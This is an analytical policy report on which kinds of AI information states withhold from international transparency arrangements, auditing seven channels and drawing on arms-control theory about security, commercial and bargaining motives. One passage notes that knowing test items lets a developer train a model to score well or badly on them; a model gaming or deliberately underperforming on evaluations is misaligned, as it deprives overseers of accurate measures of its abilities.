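# Information States Withhold from International AI Transparency Arrangements

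## Five kinds of AI information that matter between states

Governments share some information about advanced AI with one another at summits, through reporting schemes and scientific panels, and perhaps soon through an incident alert system that the United States proposed to China in September 2026. A transparency arrangement, or channel, is a standing means by which states or firms under their jurisdiction send AI information across borders. Five kinds of information mostly stay outside these channels: military and intelligence programs, national stocks of computing power, models that developers have not released or use only in-house, training secrets, and the results of government tests.

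After talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Seven weeks earlier, the US government had finished a framework for testing advanced models before release. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so only the companies in the process would see the details, and American allies outside it would have to guess. In Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump had listed the Treasury Secretary first among the officials who were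 to design the framework.

Holding both positions may be hypocritical, but they concern different information. A rival would learn from an alert about an AI incident that something has gone wrong, and from the text of a testing framework how Washington decides which models are dangerous. A government could have good reasons to share the first and withhold the second, but it could also withhold the second for poor reasons. Judging its reasons requires knowing what the information is, where it comes from and what someone else could do with it.

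### From chips to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of developing an advanced AI model. Governments commissioned the synthesis after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

The first kind of information concerns computing power, or compute, which means the specialized chips that do the arithmetic of building and running a model, along with the software and infrastructure around them. The first big round of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. A country's compute stock is the number of AI chips it has installed and usable. Analysts often count it in units equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, because a newer chip does the work of several older ones.

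The next kind of information concerns training data. Developers collect vast numbers of examples from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form that a model can learn from. How they filter and mix the data affects the model's quality, so companies have good reason to keep their methods secret.

During pre-training, the first stage of training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. Whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections between the model's artificial neurons. These strengths are numbers called model weights. Once training ends, anyone who has the file of weights and enough chips can run the model. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones. Algorithmic secrets are methods that give a better model for the same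 computing power and that the developer has not published. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power at the time of use, and less from size alone. As a result, a count of a country's chips is a weaker guide to how good its models are than it would have been a few years ago.

Developers alternate between training and testing a model until it meets their specifications. An evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or its safeguards. The abilities include unwelcome ones, such as breaking into computer systems, and safeguards are measures meant to stop users from drawing on those. A government evaluation is one that a state body runs or has someone else run.

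Last, the developer deploys the model, and may do so internally first. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively within the developing organization". Unlike a prototype, the system is doing useful work, but customers cannot use it. The developer may then release it to outsiders. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, while in a closed release, customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is based on the expectation that the most advanced systems will always be used inside the companies that build them before anyone else gets access.

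A model that outsiders have never seen can also shape the ones they will see a year later. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who described the company's model Claude as playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

### What a rival would learn at each point

Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, was unusually frank about why the United States would want information about Chinese AI. She told an Asia Society audience in July 2026 that talks with China on AI let Americans see where China is going with the technology and what its "successes and failures" are. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that she also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese official who reads that has a good reason to say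 little. Almost all the information described below poses the same problem, because the use that makes it worth asking for is often what makes it risky to share.

**Compute stocks** sit at the very start of the path. A reliable count would give a rival a rough ceiling on how large a model the country could train and on how many copies of a finished model it could run at once. An American official reading a Chinese count would also learn how well US export controls on chips are working, which is presumably one reason for Beijing not to offer one. A list of sites would go further and show where to aim an attack, whether by missile or by malware. (A total and a map are quite different disclosures, though people tend to discuss them as one.)

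**Training secrets** cover data, methods and weights. A rival that steals weights gets one finished model immediately, and the developer can't take it back. Stolen methods have no immediate benefit, but they improve every model the rival trains afterwards. A rival can also get part of the benefit without stealing either, through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. This requires only enough access to the stronger model to collect its answers, so releasing a model can help rivals even if its weights stay secret.

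**Government test results** would reveal to a rival what a model can do and where its safeguards fail. Suppose a state laboratory finds that a new model can break into a common type of industrial control system. Sharing the finding would warn every operator of such systems, but it would also show rivals which model to steal. The test questions are sensitive too, because someone who knows exactly what the examiners look for can train a model to do well, or badly, on just those items. President Trump's order accordingly classifies the process for assessing models' cyber abilities and lets the Director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decide which models are capable enough to fall under the scheme.

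A rival that learned about **internally deployed models** would know the size of the real lead, not just the lead visible in products on sale. If the hidden model speeds up research, the rival would also learn something about how that lead will change. Internal models are also better targets for spies and saboteurs than the public chatbot. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and that internal systems may be able to read the company's private code or start training runs.

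**Military and intelligence programs** can branch off from the development path at almost any point. An armed service can buy a released model, adapt an unreleased one with its own data, or train one from scratch. A rival that learned about these programs would know what it might face in a conflict and how to defeat it. For example, if a system for recognizing vehicles from the air performs badly in snow or can be fooled by a certain paint pattern, that fact could be worth more to an adversary than the program's entire budget.

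The five kinds overlap. A developer may be using a model daily that an intelligence agency has already tested and that is being adapted for a defense ministry. Publishing the test result would reveal that the model exists and roughly when it finished training. Anyone deciding what to disclose in one category has to check what it would reveal in the others.

### Withheld, unknown, unasked or public

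A government's silence can have at least four explanations, which look the same from outside. For example, the government may be hiding something, it may have nothing to hide, or nobody may have asked it.

In the first case, the government has the information, or could require it from its firms, and someone has decided not to pass it on. Only this case is withholding. The best evidence for it is a trace of the decision, which can be a refusal, a classification order, or a break in what used to be routine. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal story about such a break, in which officials told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, to pause its public reports on them. Because the reports had been coming out until that instruction, there is little doubt that someone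 chose to stop them.

Often, though, the government does not know either. Kwon and Casper argued in January 2026 that governments "generally lack fundamental visibility" into what AI companies run in-house. They describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee the companies but need oversight to get that information. The American testing framework has probably given the US government better visibility since then. For most other countries, the problem is more basic. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that most states, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. When such a state contributes nothing on the subject, the reason is a lack of knowledge rather than a decision to withhold it.

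In other cases, states have not been asked for the information through any channel. In the resolution that set up the UN panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states limited the panel and the accompanying dialogue between governments to the non-military domain, so a state that tells the panel nothing about its military AI is not refusing a request. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of the September talks between Washington and Beijing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a channel that would go much further, designed to check compliance with a future treaty. Owners and users of large computing clusters would declare those clusters and what they do with them, including model weights, training data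 and training code. No such treaty is in force, so withholding this information does not currently breach one.

This category needs care because states write the mandates. Governments that do not want a question asked can keep it off the agenda when the mandate is drafted, then truthfully report that no one raised it. This is still a choice to withhold information, but it is usually a joint one, and attributing it to one government requires evidence about who asked for the exclusion.

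Finally, the information may already be public, as with the weights of a model that anyone can download. The United States and China exchange no official count of their compute, but the UN panel could cite public estimates that give the United States 75% and China 15% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. These estimates cover only the largest machines and not each country's total. Where such estimates exist, a state withholds only the difference between the estimate and the true figure.

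In practice it saves effort to ask about these in a particular order:

1. Is the information already public, and how precisely?
2. Does the government hold it, or could it obtain it under the law as it stands?
3. Has any channel asked for it, or has the government otherwise had to decide whether to share it?

Information that remains after these questions counts as withheld. The second question is hard to answer for some governments, which could find out but have not tried, perhaps because nobody can press them for what they do not have. It seems fairest to treat a government as withholding if it could already obtain the information under existing law, for example by ordering a report, and as ignorant if it would first need a new statute.

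A Chinese official may want to know what the strongest model inside an American lab can do today. Companies publish only some of the answer. The US government probably holds another part, because developers can volunteer their models for government review up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. The government may well have test results for a model a few weeks from release, and if it does, not sharing them is withholding. But it may know little more than the public about a model that finished training last month and is used only by the lab's own engineers, so a Chinese official who treats its silence about that model as concealment may well be wrong.

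Mistakes like this add up. Suppose an analyst lists twelve things that another state has not disclosed. Four are on company websites, the state never knew three, and no one has asked for another three. Only the remaining two are refusals, and they could share a single, fairly ordinary explanation. An analyst who counted all twelve as refusals would see a government hiding everything and might advise withholding information in return.

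### Three reasons, and an order of work

A government might withhold the remaining items for three main reasons. A security reason is that disclosure would help a rival attack, evade, copy or counter something. A commercial reason is that disclosure would deprive a firm, and its country's economy, of a competitive advantage. A bargaining reason is that the government can gain leverage in a negotiation by keeping a rival uncertain or by promising to end that uncertainty.

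A single document can reflect more than one reason for withholding information. The section of Executive Order 14409 that calls for a classified benchmark also calls for intellectual-property protection and nondisclosure terms for the companies that hand over their models. Classification protects the state, while the terms for companies at least partly protect sales. A government that has both reasons will tend to cite security because it is harder for outsiders to question.

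The analysis starts by listing what information is requested and received through each transparency channel, which rules out most cases that only look like withholding. It then tests for a state's actual reason for withholding information, because the stated reason is weak evidence. The next step is to examine five categories in turn: military programs, compute stocks, unreleased and internal models, training secrets, and government tests. Only then can we decide what a state could safely share and in what form, such as a range instead of an exact number or a report delayed by a year.

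## Checking what the existing international channels carry

Before asking why a government withheld information, an analyst has to establish that the government was asked for it through a channel. The text that set up the channel usually shows this, and most of these texts are short. Commentary quickly becomes outdated. For instance, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that Presidents Trump and Xi had ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. Within about a day, both governments had announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

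### Six questions for any channel

An audit can go through the same questions each time:

1. What is in scope? The scope clause usually comes near the front, and its verb matters. A treaty that "shall not apply" to something differs from one that a state "shall not be required to apply" to it.
2. Which items does the text ask for? "Views on risks" is an item, and so is the number of operations used to train a model. A government can supply the first without revealing anything.
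3. Who reports? It may be a state, a company, or a scientist who speaks for neither.
4. Who receives the information, and may they pass it on?
5. Does anyone check it?
6. What happens to a party that doesn't answer?

The last answer affects how to read the others. If a state faces no penalty for refusing, an empty field could mean that the state is concealing something or just that nobody got around to filling it in. Recording whether anything has passed through the channel yet also helps, since some channels have been formally set up but are little used.

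### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The published basis for the newest channel, between the United States and China, is a few sentences long. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (SI is the Trump administration's name for AI) in which the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". It said they had also agreed to set up a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this wording with the Chinese version, which is nearly identical but keeps the term AI. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), says "in November 2026".

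Neither text has a scope clause, and neither excludes or calls for information about military systems, unreleased models or trade secrets. The only items they list are views and incidents, and neither government defined "incident."

Officials have described the trigger for an alert in at least two other ways. Sedensky reported that the American proposal of September 20 called for a "notification mechanism" covering AI incidents that could affect national security. By November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's position was that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. Suppose a model under test in California breaks into a hospital network in Brazil. That is certainly an AI incident, and probably a serious one, but it is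 hard to see how it affects the national security of the United States or China. An American official deciding whether to alert Beijing would get a different answer depending on which description they used.

EconoTimes noted on November 17 that public statements also did not identify who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert. One hint comes from the Chinese side, where a commerce ministry spokesperson said in September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). If the incident channel is placed under the same mechanism, economic officials will send the alerts, and they would first have to get the facts from a laboratory or a security agency.

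It is unclear whether the November exchange was a meeting of the Dialogue. Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and the leaders discussed AI there on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions was among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That account includes no session of the Dialogue, no alert threshold and no names for the channel. Trump told NBC that both sides thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to the aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

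It seems better not to count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange, because an audit is about what information changed hands, and agreeing that "humans should be involved" gives neither side any information about the other's programs. A more generous reading could count it, since neither government had specified the exchange's form. The stricter reading requires a delegation list or a readout from the Dialogue itself, and neither government appears to have published one by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

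One exchange that Bessent described in his speech would bear directly on the five categories if it took place. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the two sides expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. He mentioned testing practices but not test results, and the exchange was only an expectation. If US officials shared the methods of their own unpublished framework, China could end up knowing more about those methods than some American allies do.

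The two governments argue about computing power but do not exchange figures on it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disagreements left open in Shenzhen. When Bessent assessed Chinese chipmaking on CNBC, he cited a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China can buy under license, and guessed that China was "probably many years behind". He was drawing conclusions from China's purchases, which he would hardly need to do if China were declaring what it has.

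No one checks what passes through the incident channel, and no one has announced a penalty for failing to send an alert. This is a particular weakness in an alert system because when a state doesn't send an alert, the other side doesn't know there was anything to send, whereas everyone can see when a state leaves a question on a form blank.

### Company reports under the G7 code

In October 2023 the G7 countries issued a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI, through the Hiroshima process. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has run a reporting framework for the code. Developers fill in a seven-part questionnaire on how they identify risks, how they manage risks and secure their information, what they publish about their systems, how they govern themselves and handle incidents, how they label AI-made content, what safety research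 they fund, and how their work serves wider human interests.

The OECD published the first reports in April 2025, including ones from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The reports are online, so a Chinese ministry can read them as soon as a French one can. Reporting is voluntary, and a company that doesn't take part loses only any credit it would have earned by doing so. No inspector visits developers to check their answers.

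Most of the questions are about procedure. A developer explains how it decides that a model is safe enough to release, but the form has no question about which models it is holding back. The developer can describe how it secures its model weights without explaining how it produced them. The code does cover training data, including its quality and the protection of personal data and intellectual property, so readers learn a little about how companies handle it.

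The code's fourth action is more ambitious. It encourages developers to share evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, "as appropriate", while safeguarding intellectual property rights. The words "as appropriate" let each company decide what to share, and a company can cite the property clause as an accepted reason to withhold information. The code doesn't require governments to pass on what they receive.

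### A network of testers and two panels of scientists

Government testing bodies have their own network. It started in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

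This network is the only one of the seven channels whose regular work is government testing. Its members run joint exercises to find out whether different institutes get the same results from the same model, which is difficult because small differences in setup can change a score. For the first exercise they chose Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had already released for anyone to download. This was a sensible choice for comparing methods, but it also meant that no member had to reveal what it knew about a model that others could not obtain. The network is not based on a treaty, so a member can withhold a result without breaching any obligation.

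The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have more impressive mandates but call for even less information from states. Governments nominated advisers to the report, but independent experts write it from published evidence. The UN General Assembly gave its 40-member panel the similar job of synthesizing and analyzing existing research. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so those from China or the United States do not report on behalf of their governments. Both the report and the panel can bring together scattered public facts, which is very useful to countries with few experts of their own, but neither can require a government to disclose unpublished information.

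Governments and other participants can voluntarily share practices and lessons in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the political half of the UN arrangement. Neither half of this non-military arrangement requires states to fill in a form.

Chinese officials often describe the UN as the proper home for AI governance. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated this on September 28, when a reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes him calling for the UN to be "the main channel". Beijing may hold this view for good reasons, such as giving poorer countries a voice. But a state that prefers the UN channel is also choosing one where it isn't asked for information about its own models.

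### The two binding texts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it that month, while China took no part in the negotiations. Article 24 requires each party to report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that.

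The reports cover what the state has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies. They will mostly be about laws and institutions, and a party could submit a complete and honest report without naming any AI model. Article 25(2) goes a bit further and has the parties exchange, "as appropriate", useful information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that have come up in research.

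The exclusions in Article 3 vary in strength. Article 3(4) excludes defense entirely, stating that such matters "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but it could choose to report on them. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy. This exclusion does not affect the exchange of information under Article 25(2).

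Article 3(3) does not make clear how it applies to models that a company uses in-house. If a thousand engineers rely on a model every day, the company has arguably made it available for use, even if no customer has seen it. The parties have not had to settle this question, and a state that wanted to avoid it could argue that the engineers are still doing research.

The European Union's AI Act asks for much more, but from companies. Any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has to comply, wherever it is based, so information moves from California or Hangzhou to the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels. Article 53 requires technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, and a public summary of the training content. The minimum contents of the documentation are in Annex XI:

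- the model's design and the methods of training it, with the main design choices
- the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected it
- the computing power used in training, and how long training took
- for the most capable models, the developer's own evaluation results and details of its adversarial testing

Two of these items allow a rough estimate of how many chips a developer used. Suppose a developer declares that training took 10^26 arithmetic operations over 90 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip would do around 3 × 10^21 operations, so the training run would have needed about 32,000 chips. The AI Office would then know roughly how large one cluster was, but not how many other clusters the developer's country had.

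For models that the Act treats as carrying systemic risk, Article 55 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act defines "serious incident", while the US-China channel has no definition. Under Article 3(49), the term includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. People will still argue about borderline cases, but they will have a shared definition to work from.

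The Commission can also check what developers tell it, by demanding documents under Article 91 or evaluating a model itself under Article 92. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing a request or supplying misleading answers. No other channel covered here has a comparable penalty for refusal. Under the Act's timetable, these fines began to apply in August 2026.

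The Act's exclusions are broad too. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" and leaves member states' national security powers unchanged. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models built for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

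Article 2(8) does not fit easily with Article 52, which requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criterion for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the criterion if training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers plan runs of that size well in advance, so the Commission may learn of a model before its release, provided the developer intends to sell it in Europe. Developers mostly do not have to report models they use only internally.

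The Commission does not pass on what it receives to other governments. Article 78 obliges officials to protect "confidential business information or trade secrets", including source code, as well as public and national security interests. Article 78(5) allows them to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only if there is a confidentiality agreement with that country. So the EU may itself be withholding information, such as training details about an American model that the Japanese government would like to see.

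### How an exclusion differs from silence

An explicit exclusion is evidence that the negotiators made a decision. Someone foresaw that the convention might reach defense ministries, and the negotiators agreed on a sentence to prevent that. When a text doesn't mention a subject, the evidence of a decision is much weaker. None of these texts provides for a national count of AI chips, and none rules one out. The drafters may have rejected the idea, but it is equally possible that they never considered it.

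The two also differ in what it would take to change them. American and Chinese officials could already use the incident channel to report an accident with a military AI system, because their governments have published nothing that forbids it. (They might prefer a military line. The same September text from Xinhua includes a plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces.) The parties to the Council of Europe convention would have to amend Article 3(4) before they could require a report on the same accident. A state that wants more transparency should therefore start with subjects that an arrangement doesn't mention, where asking may be enough.

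Permissive clauses fall in between. Under Article 3(2) of the convention, a government may decline to report on its security services, but it cannot claim that the treaty prevents it from doing so. If it reports on its border police and leaves out its intelligence agency, an auditor can fairly record the omission as a choice that the treaty allows.

Under the existing channels, an American developer could use a new model internally for five months while other governments have, at most, a notice to Brussels that it exists. Suppose the developer finishes training a very large model in March and starts using it internally in April. The US government tests it in August, and the developer releases it worldwide in September. The EU's AI Office may have heard before March that a large model was coming, but from April to August no channel requires anyone to report what the model can do. If the model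 causes an incident in May, China hears about it only if American officials learn of it first and decide it is serious enough to pass on. Other governments see the August test results only if US officials choose to share them. In September, the EU can request the model's documentation, and everyone can read whatever the developer publishes.

### Where audits go wrong

The most common mistake is to count company reports as state disclosure. Reports that four American companies file with the OECD are not disclosures by the US government. Conversely, if a Chinese company publishes little, that is weak evidence about what the Chinese government would say, since the government may not have asked the company.

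Double counting is harder to notice. A developer publishes one document about a new model, then draws on it for its OECD report and its EU paperwork, and the scientists on the two expert panels cite it. An analyst who lists sources by channel will find the same facts in four places and may conclude that four arrangements are working well. Tracing each fact to its first publication usually lowers the count.

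Nominating an adviser to the *International AI Safety Report* or sending a minister to the Global Dialogue is worthwhile, but a state can do either without handing over any information. People also count this attendance as disclosure, and they make a similar mistake with announcements. Until one side sends an alert through the US-China incident channel, or at least says who would answer, a list of channels should include it with a note that it has only been announced.

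A subtler error is to read an exclusion too broadly. The EU AI Act's defense exclusion applies only to AI used "exclusively" for defense, so the Act still covers a general-purpose model on public sale even if an army also buys it. An analyst who has read only a summary such as "military AI is exempt" would wrongly conclude that the developer has no duties under the Act.

### Seven channels against five kinds of information

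In the table, "carried" means that a channel requires someone to give the substance of the category to a foreign or international body. "Partly carried" means that only some of it passes, or it passes only for some models. "Excluded" means that a clause rules out the subject, and "never asked" means that the text has no clause requesting the information or forbidding its disclosure. Facts that were already public do not count.

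| Channel | Military and intelligence programs | Compute stocks | Unreleased and internal models | Training secrets | Government test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Never asked | Never asked | Never asked | Never asked | Never asked (exchange of testing practices expected) |
| OECD reporting on the G7 code | Never asked | Never asked | Never asked | Partly carried | Never asked |
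| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Never asked | Never asked | Never asked | Never asked | Partly carried |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Never asked | Never asked | Never asked | Never asked | Never asked |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Excluded | Never asked | Never asked | Never asked | Never asked |
| Council of Europe convention | Excluded, Art. 3(4); optional for national security, Art. 3(2) | Never asked | Excluded, Art. 3(3), with an exception for exchanges of risk information | Never asked | Never asked |
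| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Excluded, Art. 2(3), if use is exclusively military or for security | Partly carried (per model) | Partly carried, despite Art. 2(8) | Partly carried | Never asked |

Some cells are debatable. One could mark the OECD's training cell "never asked" because the answers are so general, and a strict reader of Article 2(8) would mark the EU's cell for unreleased models "excluded". Neither change would alter the pattern much. No cell is marked simply "carried", and 26 of the 35 are marked "never asked". Companies supply the information in four of the five cells marked "partly carried".

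Most of the table contains no evidence of a refusal. The exclusions are concentrated in the military column, where three separate groups of drafters specified that they did not want to receive the information. No exclusion covers compute stocks, so a government could ask about chips without first removing a clause.

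## Telling security, commercial and bargaining reasons apart

An audit of the channels leaves a short list of things that a government knew, could have shared and chose to withhold. Its reason for withholding each one determines what might change its mind. A government that fears attack may agree to a less revealing request, one protecting a company may accept a promise of confidentiality, and one holding out for a better deal wants something in return. Political scientists have studied these motives separately, mostly in weapons inspections, trade disputes and the run-up to wars. Their theories suggest signs of these motives that an outsider can observe.

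### Security: what inspectors see by accident

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse to let a rival's inspectors go wherever they like because an inspector who can check a military base for banned weapons can also learn how to attack it. They use this to explain why rivals enter expensive arms races when they could in principle reach the same settlement by negotiating. The usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat on an agreement, but unrestricted inspections could end that suspicion.

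In their model, one state might arm and the other watches it. In each round, the watcher either takes a costly action, such as an attack or an arms buildup of its own, or offers a division of whatever the two dispute. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest in new weapons. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed at once, the watcher detects it with probability τ. Let G be how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than under punishment for cheating, and S what a deal saves the two sides together. Apart from a discount on future payoffs, a deal can hold if

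[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, since the watcher stops rewarding the cheater if it detects the attempt or the weapons appear. Suppose an attempt costs 0.2 and has a 10% chance of success, the deal saves 2, and the weapons are worth 10. The watcher then needs a one-in-three chance of detecting an attempt, which spies and satellites might provide. If the weapons are worth 20, it needs a chance of almost 90% and will probably insist on inspectors.

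Inspectors raise the chance of detecting cheating, but whatever else they see improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war. Beyond some level of openness, that state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. If it needs a 0.9 chance of detecting cheating, but the inspected state is safe only up to 0.7, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that without this transparency-security trade-off, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

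A state that refuses to admit monitors may not be arming in secret. As Coe and Vaynman explain in their online appendix, both sides in their model already know that the state will arm if there is no deal. The state gains nothing by hiding its arming, and stays closed only to protect its chances in a conflict.

Senior American officials misread Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. The office was responsible for hiding the weapons programs, so inspectors had good reason to visit it, but it also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In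 captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Many people have explained Iraq's behavior as Saddam's bluff to make Iran think he might still have the weapons. That would be a bargaining reason, or close to one. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation, citing research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for the bluff and plenty against it. If they are right, even investigators with access to Iraqi officials and files after the war mistook one motive for another.

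Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship takes years to build and nobody can hide one. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain was among the countries that objected to being inspected. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". The government worried especially about France finding out, because France depended on a British guarantee against German attack. Coe and Vaynman count this as a security reason, and a guarantee that nobody believed could have made war more likely. But Britain was also hiding from France that the guarantee was weaker than it seemed, which looks a lot like bargaining.

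The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Early in the negotiations, the United States had proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it couldn't safely accept them itself. Negotiators later settled on narrower inspections. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there. Changing the method of inspection made a deal possible, which is good evidence that the earlier objections were at least partly about security.

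These cases all come from negotiations between military rivals, where a security reason is most likely, so they don't show how common security reasons are elsewhere. They do suggest that a security reason is stronger when other secrets are close to what inspectors want to see, as Saddam's bodyguards were. Coe and Vaynman consider the trade-off severe in that situation.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) applied similar reasoning to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They rated each on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Verification needs closer inspection when the uses look alike, but close inspection of a widely used technology also exposes much unrelated activity. Nuclear technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but it is isolated from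 most other activity, so many states have accepted intrusive inspections of it. Vaynman and Volpe place technologies that are widely used and whose uses are hard to tell apart in a "dead zone". They put five there, including drones and cyber weapons, and found only one arms control agreement among them, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

They expect AI to fall in the dead zone as well. They did not rate AI, so this is a forecast, and it concerns limits on military AI, which require much more information than a warning about an accident does. Still, the reasoning seems sound for a model's code and training methods, which look much the same whether the user is a bank or an air force. This similarity also creates a problem for an analyst, because a government can give a plausible security reason for withholding almost anything about AI.

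### Commercial: when competitors would adapt

Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call information sensitive if spreading it would let others change their behavior in ways that hurt whoever disclosed it, a harm they call an adaptation cost. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders learned which graves to dig up so that they could scatter the remains. A company faces the same problem when a competitor learns its production costs or a formula that took years to develop.

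A government faces a disclosure dilemma only if it would also gain something by disclosing, such as clearing its name. Canada faced one in 1998, when Brazil accused it of illegally subsidizing its aircraft industry. In a draft chapter of the book, Carnegie and Carson write that the Canadian government had a large amount of information that could have helped to clear it, but withheld much of it. A government that was only trying to improve its bargaining position would have published whatever helped its case. Withholding favorable facts is therefore one of the better signs of a commercial reason, at least if the facts concern a company's business.

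International organizations can make disclosure less harmful by receiving the details in confidence and publishing only their conclusions. Carnegie and Carson found that almost half of the organizations in their data have some process for doing this. National regulators can do something similar. A law article summarized by The Living Library describes agencies that share trade secrets with noncommercial users while keeping competitors from exploiting them. A government whose only worry is that a competitor will copy something should be fairly willing to accept such an arrangement, provided it trusts the people who keep the secrets.

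Even when confidentiality is guaranteed, a government can be selective about what it shares. Carnegie and Carson point out that states can supply or withhold sensitive information to influence whom an organization investigates. For example, a state could give inspectors confidential evidence about its rivals and nothing about itself.

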